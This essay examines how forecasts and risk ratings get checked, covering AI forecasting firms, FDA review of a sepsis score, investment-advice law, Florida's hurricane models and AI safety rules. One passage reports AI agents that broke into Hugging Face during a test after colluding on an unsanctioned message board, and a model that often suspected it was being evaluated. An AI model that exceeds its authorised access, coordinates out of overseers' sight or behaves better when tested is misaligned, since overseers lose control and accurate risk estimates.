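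The direct remedy is for an outsider to check the forecasts the company sold. The checker could draw 200 at random from the company's full ledger, resolve them without seeing the probabilities, and publish the score. Customers may object to a stranger reading their questions, but a confidentiality agreement can keep the questions private and still let the checker publish the results. If each forecast takes 13 minutes, as it did for the person who checked FutureSearch's automatic resolutions, the work would take about 43 hours, which a small company could afford once a year.

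The checker would still have to check that the ledger is complete. Billing records can help. If a company charged for 3,000 forecasts but its ledger lists only 2,600, the company needs to explain why the other 400 are missing.

### Checkers with interests of their own

Few people know enough about AI forecasting to check it, and many of those who do work for a company that sells it. In 2024, one such company, FutureSearch, criticised four papers claiming that AI systems rivalled or beat human forecasters. Its critique, *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, opens with a disclaimer that if simple AI systems could forecast that well, "this would obsolete a lot of our work".

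The disclaimer is unusually useful because it shows which conclusion would benefit the company, so readers could look for signs that FutureSearch had been too hard on its rivals. FutureSearch also gave reasons that others could examine. A critic with an interest in the outcome can still be right, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, a paper by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, reached a similar view the next year. It urged caution about claims of human-level forecasting because of leaks and the difficulty of extrapolating from tests to real use.

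FutureSearch also owns a test, BTF-3 (Bench to the Future 3). AI agents forecast 1,907 questions that have already resolved, using a frozen copy of the web so that they can't look up the answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the results on its website. It didn't run the test itself, and it says that the scores come from FutureSearch's own page.

Epoch AI leaves FutureSearch's "SOTA" (state of the art) entry out of the chart because it combines several runs of the company's agents and is not a single model. The chart still includes models running inside FutureSearch's forecasting agent, alongside models running on their makers' software, so FutureSearch competes in a test it owns.

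Republishing a score does not check it. Epoch AI also copies its ForecastBench results from the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard, so three websites that show the same figure may all depend on one calculation. An advantage of ForecastBench is that its owner sells no forecasting system and Dominus could recompute its scores from public files.

### Outside review of AI developers

When an AI developer rates the danger of its own model, outside reviewers check the rating by testing the model, examining incidents or reading the company's rules. They can't simply rescore the forecast, because the rating is often a word rather than a probability and the harm is rare.

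In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR published these findings under its own name, so the public did not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone.

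Such a review depends on what the company's staff can tell the reviewer. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was how the researcher had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who read about the case may become more careful about what they tell a reviewer.

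Testing the model directly has a different weakness, because even a fully independent tester will underestimate the risk if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). The Gujarat auditors had a similar problem, because plants knew the date of each audit and could run their filters that day. The engineering colleges could arrive unannounced, but hiding a test is harder when the model checks for signs of one.

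Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read the published safety rules of twelve AI companies and scored them against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. On independent oversight:

- All twelve companies scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference or suppression.
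- Seven scored 0% on internal audit, including OpenAI and Meta.
- On external audit, G42, a company from Abu Dhabi, scored 90%, Anthropic 75% and OpenAI 50%. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored 10% each.

An audit could be narrow even if the score was high. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could confirm that the company had followed its procedure without checking whether a rating of "low" was right.

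Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored only companies' written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Here too, the scorers had helped design the test, because one of them, Siméon Campos, had led the earlier paper that supplied the scoring scheme. They published their reasons and quotations for all 780 scores, so a company or reader can contest any of them. Some companies have changed their rules since the study appeared in December 2025.

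Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditor deadline.

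An outside auditor could find errors that a company's own staff have missed or preferred not to raise. But if each company picks its auditor, negotiates the fee and decides what to publish, the auditors will have much the same incentives as auditors in Gujarat had before the reform. The government could reduce the problem at little cost by assigning auditors from an approved list, charging each company a fixed fee and letting the auditors publish their conclusions without dangerous technical details.

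## What pre-market review examines in medicine, and which tools escape it

In the United States, the FDA acts somewhat like an assigned auditor with a fixed fee. It reviews the evidence for certain prediction tools before a company may sell them, and it can refuse permission. But many clinical prediction tools never go through this review, and the evidence for those that do usually comes from the company itself.

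### Intended use and the three routes

Review starts from the company's own statement of what its product is for. According to FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, a product's risk class depends on its intended use and its indications for use, meaning the patients and conditions it is for. A company that offers a sepsis score only for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis therefore has less to prove than one that claims to detect sepsis in any hospital patient.

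Class I products need only general controls, such as registration, labelling rules and reports of adverse events. Class II products also need special controls, which can include clinical testing, as an official explains in an FDA transcript. Class III is for products whose risks these controls cannot adequately manage. Products that need review reach the market by three main routes:

| Route | Which products | What the company must show |
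|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II products that resemble one already on sale | The new product is as safe and effective as the existing one |
| De Novo authorisation | New kinds of product that do not need class III treatment | Controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and the probable benefits outweigh the risks |
| Premarket approval | Class III products | Valid scientific evidence shows that the product itself is safe and effective |

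Nearly all AI devices take the first route, called 510(k) after a section of the law. The company compares its product with an existing one, the predicate, which must have the same intended use. The technology may differ if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* explains that the agency usually decides within 90 days, using the information the company submits. That information can include clinical results, laboratory tests and software checks.

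The De Novo route is for products without a predicate. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, reviewers can ask for more data, which the company must supply within 180 days. If the FDA declines the request, the product stays in class III and the company may not sell it. If the FDA grants it, later products can use the product as a predicate. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* calls the third route the most stringent.

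### The Sepsis ImmunoScore

In April 2024 the FDA authorised its first AI tool for sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, 11 months after its maker, Prenosis, applied. The tool went through the De Novo route because it had no predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. It uses up to 22 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and blood test results, to estimate the risk that they have sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. Doctors order it like a laboratory test for patients they already suspect of having sepsis, whereas Epic's model scores patients automatically.

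Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, report that Prenosis built the model from the records of 2,366 patients. The main test used 698 patients from three hospitals that had supplied none of those records. The AUC was 0.81, and the tool's four risk categories separated the patients well:

| Risk category | Patients | Had or developed sepsis within 24 hours |
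|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 (3%) |
| Medium | 157 | 20 (13%) |
| High | 276 | 101 (37%) |
| Very high | 33 | 23 (70%) |

The AUC of 0.81 covers two tasks. The AUC was 0.84 for recognising the 99 patients who already had sepsis and 0.76 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.84) for predicting sepsis in the 52 who developed it later. The second figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants a forecast, but it is based on about half the 100 cases that the old rule of thumb requires.

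The tool also gives a score from 0 to 100 that looks like a probability. The FDA's decision summary, which appears in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, warns doctors not to read it as one. The "very high" category begins at a score of 87.2, so if scores were probabilities, at least 87% of those patients should have had sepsis. In testing, only 70% did, and the top of the 95% interval was 84%. Prenosis had calibrated the score on the patients used to build the model, but that calibration did not hold for the test patients. The FDA's main criteria tested whether sepsis became more common with each higher category, so a tool can pass this kind of review with good discrimination and poor calibration.

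The decision summary describes the study by Bhargava and colleagues as a retrospective study of prospectively collected data. That is more accurate than their own label, "prospective", which they use because the hospitals collected records and blood samples as patients came in. Prenosis calculated the scores later, partly from frozen blood, so the study was a backtest. It was careful, because Prenosis had already locked the algorithm and the category boundaries, and the doctors who decided which patients had sepsis did not see the scores.

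Prenosis paid for part of the study, as did five US government agencies. Nine of the authors were affiliated with Prenosis. One of them, the corresponding author Nathan Shapiro, also worked at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which supplied 356 of the 698 patients. This external validation was therefore not independent.

The FDA's review improved Prenosis's evidence. Prenosis had planned a single test group that included patients from the hospitals where it had developed the model. The FDA told it to separate those patients, so the main result comes from other hospitals. The FDA also recommends that outside doctors decide who had the disease. Prenosis had used doctors from each patient's own hospital, so it had doctors elsewhere judge 70 of the cases again. They reached the same conclusion as the original doctors in 68.

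Reviewers also worried about the seven patients with sepsis whom the tool had rated low-risk, because a low rating could delay treatment. Further analysis showed that one of the seven had gone to intensive care within 24 hours and none had died. Seven patients are too few to rule out serious danger, but a seller that publishes only an AUC doesn't have to examine such cases.

Prenosis also tested whether the risk categories predicted which patients would need a ventilator. The decision summary states plainly that this result missed its acceptance criterion, whereas the journal article reports the same figures as a statistically significant trend. Both can be true, because the criterion required a clearer separation between categories than the test for a trend did.

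But the summary also contradicts itself. It describes the three test hospitals as independent of those used to train and tune the algorithm, yet its table lists two of them as tuning sites, with 180 patients between them. Only the third, in Boston, was entirely new to the developers. Prenosis used tuning patients to check the model and decide whether it needed more training. The table does not show that any patient was in both the tuning and test groups, and the effect on the result may have been small.

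The study did not test whether the tool changed treatment or saved lives. The FDA authorised it as an aid to assessing risk, based on evidence that it ranks patients usefully, so a buyer should not take the authorisation as evidence of better outcomes.

In its order, FDA (2024) imposed conditions that also apply to later sepsis tools of the same type. Among other things, the company must:

- test the algorithm on different data from those used to build it, from a representative group of patients
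- justify how it decided who had sepsis, and report results for relevant groups of patients
- show that the intended users can interpret the results correctly
- describe the data and test results on the label, along with situations in which the tool may work less well
- monitor performance after sale and tell users how well the tool currently works

Several of these match what TRIPOD+AI asks of researchers, but here a company that ignores them can lose the right to sell its product.

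### The exemption for decision-support software

The 21st Century Cures Act also removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It uses medical information about the patient, or general sources such as treatment guidelines.
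- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA interprets these conditions. Its 2022 guidance treated software that gives a risk score or probability as a device, according to MedTech Dive. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 guidance went beyond the law and held back innovation.

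The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026. The current version of its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) still says that software which gives one specific answer instead of a list of options fails the third condition. But if only one answer is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The document does not define "clinically appropriate". A later FDA could reverse this policy without Congress because the law itself has not changed.

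*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, and calls this unusual for such a substantial change. A day later the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

The guidance gives pairs of examples that show which risk scores now escape review:

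| Risk score for doctors | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Future heart disease or stroke, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No review |
| The same, but within the next 24 hours | Device |
| Death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help plan the operation | No review |
| Death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care | Device |

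Alarms for sepsis or stroke also remain devices, as does software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings. Adding certain data can bring a tool back under review. For example, the heart-disease score in the first row becomes a device if it uses genetic data with no established relevance.

The FDA uses urgency to decide which tools need review because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A doctor planning a transplant has time to weigh a score against other evidence, but a doctor who must respond to an alarm within minutes does not.

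That is a good reason to review urgent tools first, but it leaves out the forecasts that users find hardest to check. A hospital can see within a day whether a 24-hour forecast came true. A doctor who uses a ten-year heart-risk score, such as QRISK3 in England, will rarely learn whether it was right for a particular patient. Having time to think about the score doesn't help much when there is nothing to compare it with, and the doctor could go years without noticing that it is a third too high.

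The fourth condition should help, because the FDA recommends that exempt software describe its data, method and validation results in plain language. One example in the guidance is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases but did not adequately disclose which facts about the patient it used, or whether the development and test data were independent. The FDA counts that tool as a device. A company can therefore keep an exempt product's formula secret, but it has to disclose some other information about the product. The company decides for itself whether it has disclosed enough, and no reviewer checks this before the sale. Hospitals have a second way to get this information, through the federal source attributes, but those disappear on 28 December.

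Some tools have reached the market without review even though the guidance treats them as devices. Bhargava and colleagues wrote in late 2024 that the FDA had authorised no AI tool for sepsis other than the one they studied, though hospitals were using many, including Epic's. So even when the rules seem to require review, a buyer cannot assume that a regulator has examined the tool.

### Updates and duties after sale

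A company that changes a cleared product needs a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company makes that judgment itself. This process works for equipment that rarely changes, but a developer may want to retrain a prediction model every few months.

Since a 2022 change in the law, companies have been able to agree on updates with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what result the new version must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's public database shows whether a product has a plan. IntelliSep, a blood test for sepsis risk that the FDA cleared again in November 2025, is listed as not having one.

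The ImmunoScore's authorisation does not let hospitals adjust the score to their own patients. The test results therefore describe the version that hospitals use, but a hospital cannot correct scores that are too high for its patients.

After the sale, companies must report serious adverse events and allow FDA inspections at any time. Adverse-event reports are better at revealing a broken pump than a wrong probability, which shows up only over many patients, so for a prediction tool the order's requirement to monitor performance matters more than those reports. But the order requires Prenosis only to give current performance figures to its users and does not require it to publish them, so a rival or a hospital still deciding whether to buy may never see them.

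### Europe

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies check most medical prediction software. The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally requires this check for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and it has no broad exemption like the one in the Cures Act. A long-term heart-risk score that escapes review in the United States would therefore usually need a certificate in the EU.

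The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, as polluting plants in Gujarat did with their auditors before the reform. National authorities supervise the notified bodies and can withdraw their status.

The EU AI Act adds requirements for AI devices that need this check, including rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as 2 August 2028.

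### Does review cure the conflict of interest?

The ImmunoScore shows that a company can design, help fund and carry out the study on which its authorisation depends. The FDA checks the company's evidence but does not normally run its own patient study to repeat the test. It does not usually inspect a company's facilities before a 510(k) clearance, though it can demand access to a company's records during a De Novo review. For some devices, a company may send its 510(k) to an FDA-recognised private reviewer.

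The 510(k) route has a further weakness. Reviewers judge whether a product is as good as its predicate, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older product. If each product in this chain is slightly worse than the last, by too little for a modest study to detect, the newest could be much worse than the first. The special controls for sepsis tools reduce this risk by requiring clinical testing of each new tool, but many other types of device have no such requirement.

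A buyer who reads "FDA-cleared" in an advertisement can't tell whether the product was tested on patients, and often can't see how strong the evidence was. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined public documents for 903 AI devices. Clinical performance studies were reported for 56% of the devices, and the documents for another 24% stated that none had been done. Of the reported studies, 8% were prospective and 2% were randomised. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, and software that only sharpens an image may not need a clinical study.

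Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, some more than once. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that review had missed problems that soon appeared in use. The recalls also show the system working after the sale, because a recall can correct or remove a faulty product.

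Defenders of review can point out that the FDA has powers no journal or independent tester has. It can demand more data, refuse permission to sell, and order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm. The demand for more data improved the ImmunoScore study, and the power to refuse permission gives companies a reason to comply. Companies start most recalls themselves, but they know that the FDA can force one. Review therefore makes it harder for sellers to act on their conflict of interest, although it doesn't remove the conflict.

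Pre-market review shows much less about how often sellers fail. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence when it grants a De Novo request, but if a company withdraws its request or misses the deadline for more data, the FDA does not post the order that closes the case. The public record of De Novo reviews therefore omits some tools whose makers could not or would not supply the evidence.

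## Publishing forecasts without pre-market review

Prenosis needed FDA permission to sell its sepsis score, and the review took 11 months. A company that sells forecasts of elections, floods or share prices generally needs no permission, and no US regulator reviews its evidence first. American law would make such a review hard to introduce. It would also be hard to carry out, because most published forecasts lack several things that medical reviewers rely on.

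### What medical reviewers rely on

The first is a fixed intended use. The ImmunoScore is for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis, so reviewers knew what evidence to ask for. Many forecasters name no use. Epoch AI sells advice on AI trends, and its *General Disclaimer of Consulting Services* describes the advice as purely informational and tells clients not to base a decision on it alone. That is a sensible precaution for a small non-profit, but without a stated use, a reviewer could not work out how accurate the advice needs to be.

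Accuracy for one use doesn't guarantee accuracy for another. Aitken and colleagues imagine a minister who sends farmers rain forecasts from a model with excellent overall scores. The model often predicts drizzle on dry days, so it predicts more than twice as many wet days as there are. Farmers who need a dry day for the harvest can hardly use it.

Medical reviewers also know which patients a tool is for, and can insist that the test patients resemble them. For a forecaster, the equivalent of those patients is the set of questions that customers will ask. A company that issues weekly flood warnings for one river basin can define that set exactly, but a company that answers any question cannot. Its good results on elections may be little evidence that it can predict whether a customer's supplier will go bankrupt.

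The ImmunoScore's forecasts are easy to check because sepsis cases are common and the forecasts resolve within 24 hours. The Texas water forecasts are almost as easy to check, since the system issues them weekly and they all resolve within 12 weeks. A forecast that a particular bank will fail within five years is harder to check, and forecasts of AI disasters are harder still, because the events are rare and a warning may prevent them.

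The FDA also authorises a particular version of a product. If a forecasting company had to wait 11 months for authorisation, the language model inside its system would probably be out of date before the first sale. Reviewers could instead approve a test that every new version must pass, as the FDA does with its change control plans. That would work only for forecasts that resolve quickly.

Finally, the FDA can refuse permission to sell a test, so Prenosis had good reason to change its test when the agency told it to. A forecasting company can ignore a critic who asks for a similar change and keep selling its forecasts.

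### Lowe v. SEC

The FDA has this power because the law treats a sepsis score as a medical device. A forecast in a newsletter is speech, and American courts very rarely let the government stop speech before publication.

The leading case on forecasts for sale involved Christopher Lowe, a convicted fraudster who ran a registered investment advice firm. His offences included taking money from a client. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked the firm's registration in 1981, but Lowe kept publishing newsletters that recommended shares to thousands of subscribers, so the SEC asked the courts to stop him. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that the government may license a profession even if this indirectly affects speech.

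In 1985, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the newsletters fell within the Investment Advisers Act's exclusion for "bona fide publications", so Lowe was not an investment adviser under the Act and did not have to register. Congress had mainly wanted to regulate personal advice.

The Free Speech Center's *Lowe v. Securities and Exchange Commission (1985)* presents the case as a strong statement against restraining publication in advance. That description fits the three justices who relied on the First Amendment, but the majority decided the case by interpreting the Act and left the constitutional question open. Congress could therefore rewrite the Act to cover newsletters, though a court might well strike the change down. In 1999 a federal court in Washington relied on the First Amendment when it ruled that publishers of impersonal advice on commodity trading need not register with the Commodity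 Futures Trading Commission, which now oversees Kalshi.

The protection has three main limits.

The publisher's exclusion does not cover personal advice. A share-rating service that shows every subscriber the same ratings looks much like Lowe's newsletter, while an AI system that asks about a customer's savings and then recommends what to buy looks much more like an adviser.

The publication also has to be bona fide, which the Supreme Court took to mean disinterested commentary rather than promotion by a "tout". The SEC accused Yun Soo Oh Park, who ran a stock-picking website, of buying shares before recommending them and selling as his followers bought. In 2000, a court refused to dismiss the case because the SEC had alleged that the site was not bona fide, according to the Maine Legislature's commentary on its own securities law. A publisher can thus lose its protection by hiding a stake,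 and a company that discloses its bets is in a much better position.

Fraud is the third limit. In 2002 the newsletter publisher Pirate Investor sold a $1,000 report that promised a quick profit on one company's shares and claimed that an insider had confirmed the date of a coming announcement. The courts found that the insider had not confirmed the date, rejected a First Amendment defence and ordered the defendants to pay about $1.5 million. Lying about a forecast's source or the publisher's past results can be fraud, but publishing a forecast that turns out wrong is not in itself fraud. In each of these cases the government acted after publication, when customers had already paid.

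### Rules on advertising and credit ratings

Registered investment advisers face stricter rules. Since November 2022 the SEC's marketing rule has covered "hypothetical performance", meaning results that none of the adviser's actual portfolios achieved, such as those from backtests and simulated portfolios. An adviser may advertise such results only if it has procedures to ensure they are relevant to the intended audience and explains its assumptions and the risks. The SEC has said that advisers generally can't meet these conditions when advertising to the general public. A registered adviser would therefore have trouble putting simulated portfolios like FutureSearch's on an open web page.

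The SEC's first case under the rule was against Titan, an investment app that had advertised an annualised return of up to 2,700% on a cryptocurrency strategy after only three weeks of results. A gain of about 21% in three weeks would produce that figure. Titan paid over $1 million in 2023. Weeks later the SEC fined nine more advisers a total of $850,000 for showing hypothetical results on their websites without the required procedures. The SEC has caught some bad figures under the rule, but these cases don't show how many remain. The rule also doesn't apply to publishers who, like Lowe, don't have to register.

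The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers many more sellers. It requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, and an advertiser that cites tests must have them. This requirement applies to a claim like "Our forecasts are 90% accurate," but not to a single forecast such as "there is an 87% chance that Chong will win."

Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, independent tests found that it was 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance. Workado had to notify customers and stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support, but it paid no fine. A dishonest seller could reasonably conclude that advertising an invented figure is worth the risk until the FTC notices.

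Credit rating agencies are the only forecasters in this group that must publish something like a forecast ledger. A rating is a forecast of how likely a borrower is to default. Each agency registered with the SEC must report, for every grade, what share of its ratings changed, ended in default or were withdrawn over one, three and ten years. Counting withdrawn ratings matters because an agency could otherwise withdraw a rating shortly before a default and keep the default out of its record. Each agency must also release its rating histories for free, after one year if the borrower paid for the rating and after two years otherwise.

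Congress has forbidden the SEC to regulate the substance of credit ratings or the methods behind them, so rating agencies must publish their results but need no approval. Publishing results did not prevent the worst failure in the industry's history. The agencies were already publishing default statistics when they gave top ratings to a huge number of mortgage securities. According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, 83% of those that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. A good record on company bonds was little evidence that the agencies could rate new kinds of security, whose issuers chose and paid the agency. The rules are stricter now, but ratings still don't state probabilities, so the statistics can be used to test discrimination but not calibration.

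### Florida's review of hurricane models

Florida has a system much closer to medical review. Several insurers failed after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and three years later the state created a commission to examine the computer models that forecast hurricane losses. Private companies own most of these models. A typical one simulates many storms, estimates the damage to each building and calculates what insurers would have to pay. An insurer that uses such a forecast to justify its home insurance prices must take it from a model the commission has accepted, and may not adjust the forecast.

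The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Every two years the commission revises its standards, which cover meteorology, statistics, damage to buildings, insurance calculations and software, among other subjects.
2. A company submits a public document with evidence that its model meets each standard. Companies had to give notice for the current round by 1 November 2026.
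3. A team of specialists visits the company and inspects the model. The team can report a fault but may not tell the company how to correct it.
4. The commission questions the company and votes in public. A model that fails one standard fails the whole review, though the company can appeal within 30 days.
5. Acceptance lapses after a fixed time. For models that pass in 2027, it ends on 1 November 2029.

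The acceptance letter specifies the exact model version and limits its use to residential insurance in Florida. A company that discovers its customers have a different version must report the difference without delay. Florida is therefore reviewing a stable product with a fixed use and a defined population, and it can refuse a model. Outcomes are infrequent, however, because severe hurricanes seldom hit the same place twice in a decade.

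The companies would not reveal their methods in public meetings, where competitors could listen. A Florida Senate analysis explains that competitors could copy a fully published model, making it worthless to its owner. The commission therefore discusses trade secrets in closed sessions. According to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Commission Structure* (2025), staff clear the room, keep phones and laptops out of reach, and give everyone's notes to the company at the end. The commission records the session but may not vote in it, and the recording is exempt from public-records law.

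This is a good way to handle a secret formula, because experts can see how the model works, which outsiders never could with FRAX, and the owner keeps its business. The public still can't tell whether the experts asked the right questions. Florida partly makes up for this with a public model that university researchers built and that has to pass the same review. Under *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*, insurers can inspect all the public model's assumptions, and the state's insurance regulator can use the model to check the prices they request.

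Members of the commission may not contact the companies outside official visits. They must recuse themselves from a vote if they, a relative or a business associate would directly gain or lose from it. But the rules accept more general conflicts as unavoidable among experts, and the law reserves one seat for an insurance company's actuary. In November 2025 that seat was vacant, as were the seats for experts in statistics, meteorology, computer systems and insurance finance. This left the commission with seven of its twelve members, the minimum it needs for an official vote.

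A deeper problem is that acceptance only shows that a model meets the commission's standards, which is how the commission defines "accurate." Those standards include a comparison with losses from past hurricanes, but that is only a backtest.

The Federal Reserve staff paper *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield, 2026) compared the seven models approved in 2021. In an average postcode area, the standard deviation of their loss forecasts was 31% of the mean. All seven start from the same storm records, so Heitfield attributes the disagreement mainly to the developers' judgments. The models were all approved even though forecasts that far apart can't all be close to the truth.

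The disagreement seems to cost homeowners money. Heitfield estimates that a typical homeowner would have paid $50 to $90 less a year if the disagreement had been a tenth smaller. The data can't show whether insurers charge more because they are unsure of the risk or because they "cherry pick" the model that justifies the highest price. *Pricing climate risk*, a separate study of nearly two decades of Florida premiums, found that each extra dollar of forecast loss went with about five dollars more in premiums, according to the Risky Science Podcast. A model that forecasts too much damage is therefore very expensive for the public.

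Other critics think the review gives political choices a scientific appearance. *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (2017) argues that model builders choose among conflicting theories partly based on which results they prefer. Weinkle (2013), in *The Prediction Racket*, describes officials who turn to models to reduce uncertainty but keep finding more risk.

The best-known dispute concerned the modelling company RMS, now part of Moody's. St. John reported in *Florida Insurers rely on dubious storm model* that RMS took four scientists aside at a conference and asked them to agree on how hurricane activity had changed. All four already believed it was rising, which many of their colleagues disputed. Pielke (2010), who also supervised Weinkle's thesis, urged RMS to stop making such near-term forecasts, partly because some of its clients gained when forecasts put the risk above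 the historical average. Florida's review offers limited protection because it covers the models behind insurers' price requests, but not those used by the reinsurers that insure them. Homeowners can end up paying for the reinsurers' higher charges.

These criticisms show that approval is weak evidence of accuracy, but they are not a good argument for abolishing the review. Heitfield could measure the disagreement only because the commission makes every company publish forecasts for the same houses in the same places. Florida's is the only US government that regulates models of flood losses, according to Dusseau et al. (2026), so buyers elsewhere have no such comparison. Woodwell Climate's *Rebuilding Insurance for a Climate Future* (2025) proposes a standard national catastrophe model against which regulators could evaluate private ones. Sellers of AI forecasts could offer a similar comparison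 without any regulator if they all answered the same list of questions.

### What AI developers have to publish

AI developers face newer rules for forecasts of harm from their own models. The two most important are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU AI Act.

| | SB 53 | EU code, safety chapter |
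|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500 million | Companies that sign and whose models could pose "systemic risk" |
| What they write | A safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment | A safety framework and, for each new model, a report that estimates the risks |
| Who sees it | The public, with some redactions | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
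| Approval before release | None | None |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both require the developer to assess the risk and let it decide whether to release the model. The EU has more power after release. Since August 2026, the Act as adopted has allowed the European Commission to demand information, test a model, and restrict or withdraw it.

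Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires developers to give a probability of harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But developers can describe that risk in words, and the EU code also accepts qualitative estimates, so a rating like Anthropic's "low" is allowed. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which can include underestimates.

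Signatories to the code have to make one forecast that outsiders could score. Each must estimate when it will first develop a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Events will show how accurate the estimate was, probably within a few years. But signatories send the estimate to the AI Office, and they have to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. If the AI Office released old estimates after a delay, as the SEC requires for credit ratings, outsiders could compare the developers' forecasting records.

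### Whether to require review before sale

The best argument for review is that buyers often can't recognise a good forecast. In another of Aitken and colleagues' examples, an official pays a start-up millions of dollars for rain forecasts that beat the historical average by 30%, unaware that free software would have beaten it by 45%. If buyers can't tell the difference, sellers who spend money on accuracy will lose to those who don't. A fine also comes too late for a farmer who has already lost a crop by relying on a false forecast.

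The arguments against pre-market review are stronger for forecasts than for medical devices. Many forecasts are about the government itself, such as whether it will lose an election, a war or control of inflation. An agency that could block those forecasts would have a worse conflict of interest than most sellers. Review is also slow, and approval can make a forecast look more reliable than it is, as Florida's definition of "accurate" shows.

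It makes more sense to regulate how people use a forecast than whether a company may publish it. Florida lets anyone publish any hurricane forecast, but restricts which ones insurers can use to set prices. That avoids most of the free-speech problem and puts the review where a bad forecast would do the most harm. Governments that buy flood warnings could similarly buy only from sellers who keep a complete ledger of their forecasts, without a new law on publishing.

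*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving forecasts much more influence by making the regulation of AI developers depend on them. An outside agency would run AI systems that can read each developer's code, training runs and research notes. These systems would forecast the probability of specified disasters if the developer carried on as planned. A high enough probability would trigger a pause, and work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a set time.

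The questions would be as exact as those on a betting exchange. For example, if OpenAI releases a future model by June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards, will an incident to which that model contributed substantially kill at least a million people by June 2029? Abaluck argues that rules based on what a model has already been shown to do may take effect too late. That is a good reason to use forecasts, but basing rules on them would also make a biased forecast far more valuable.

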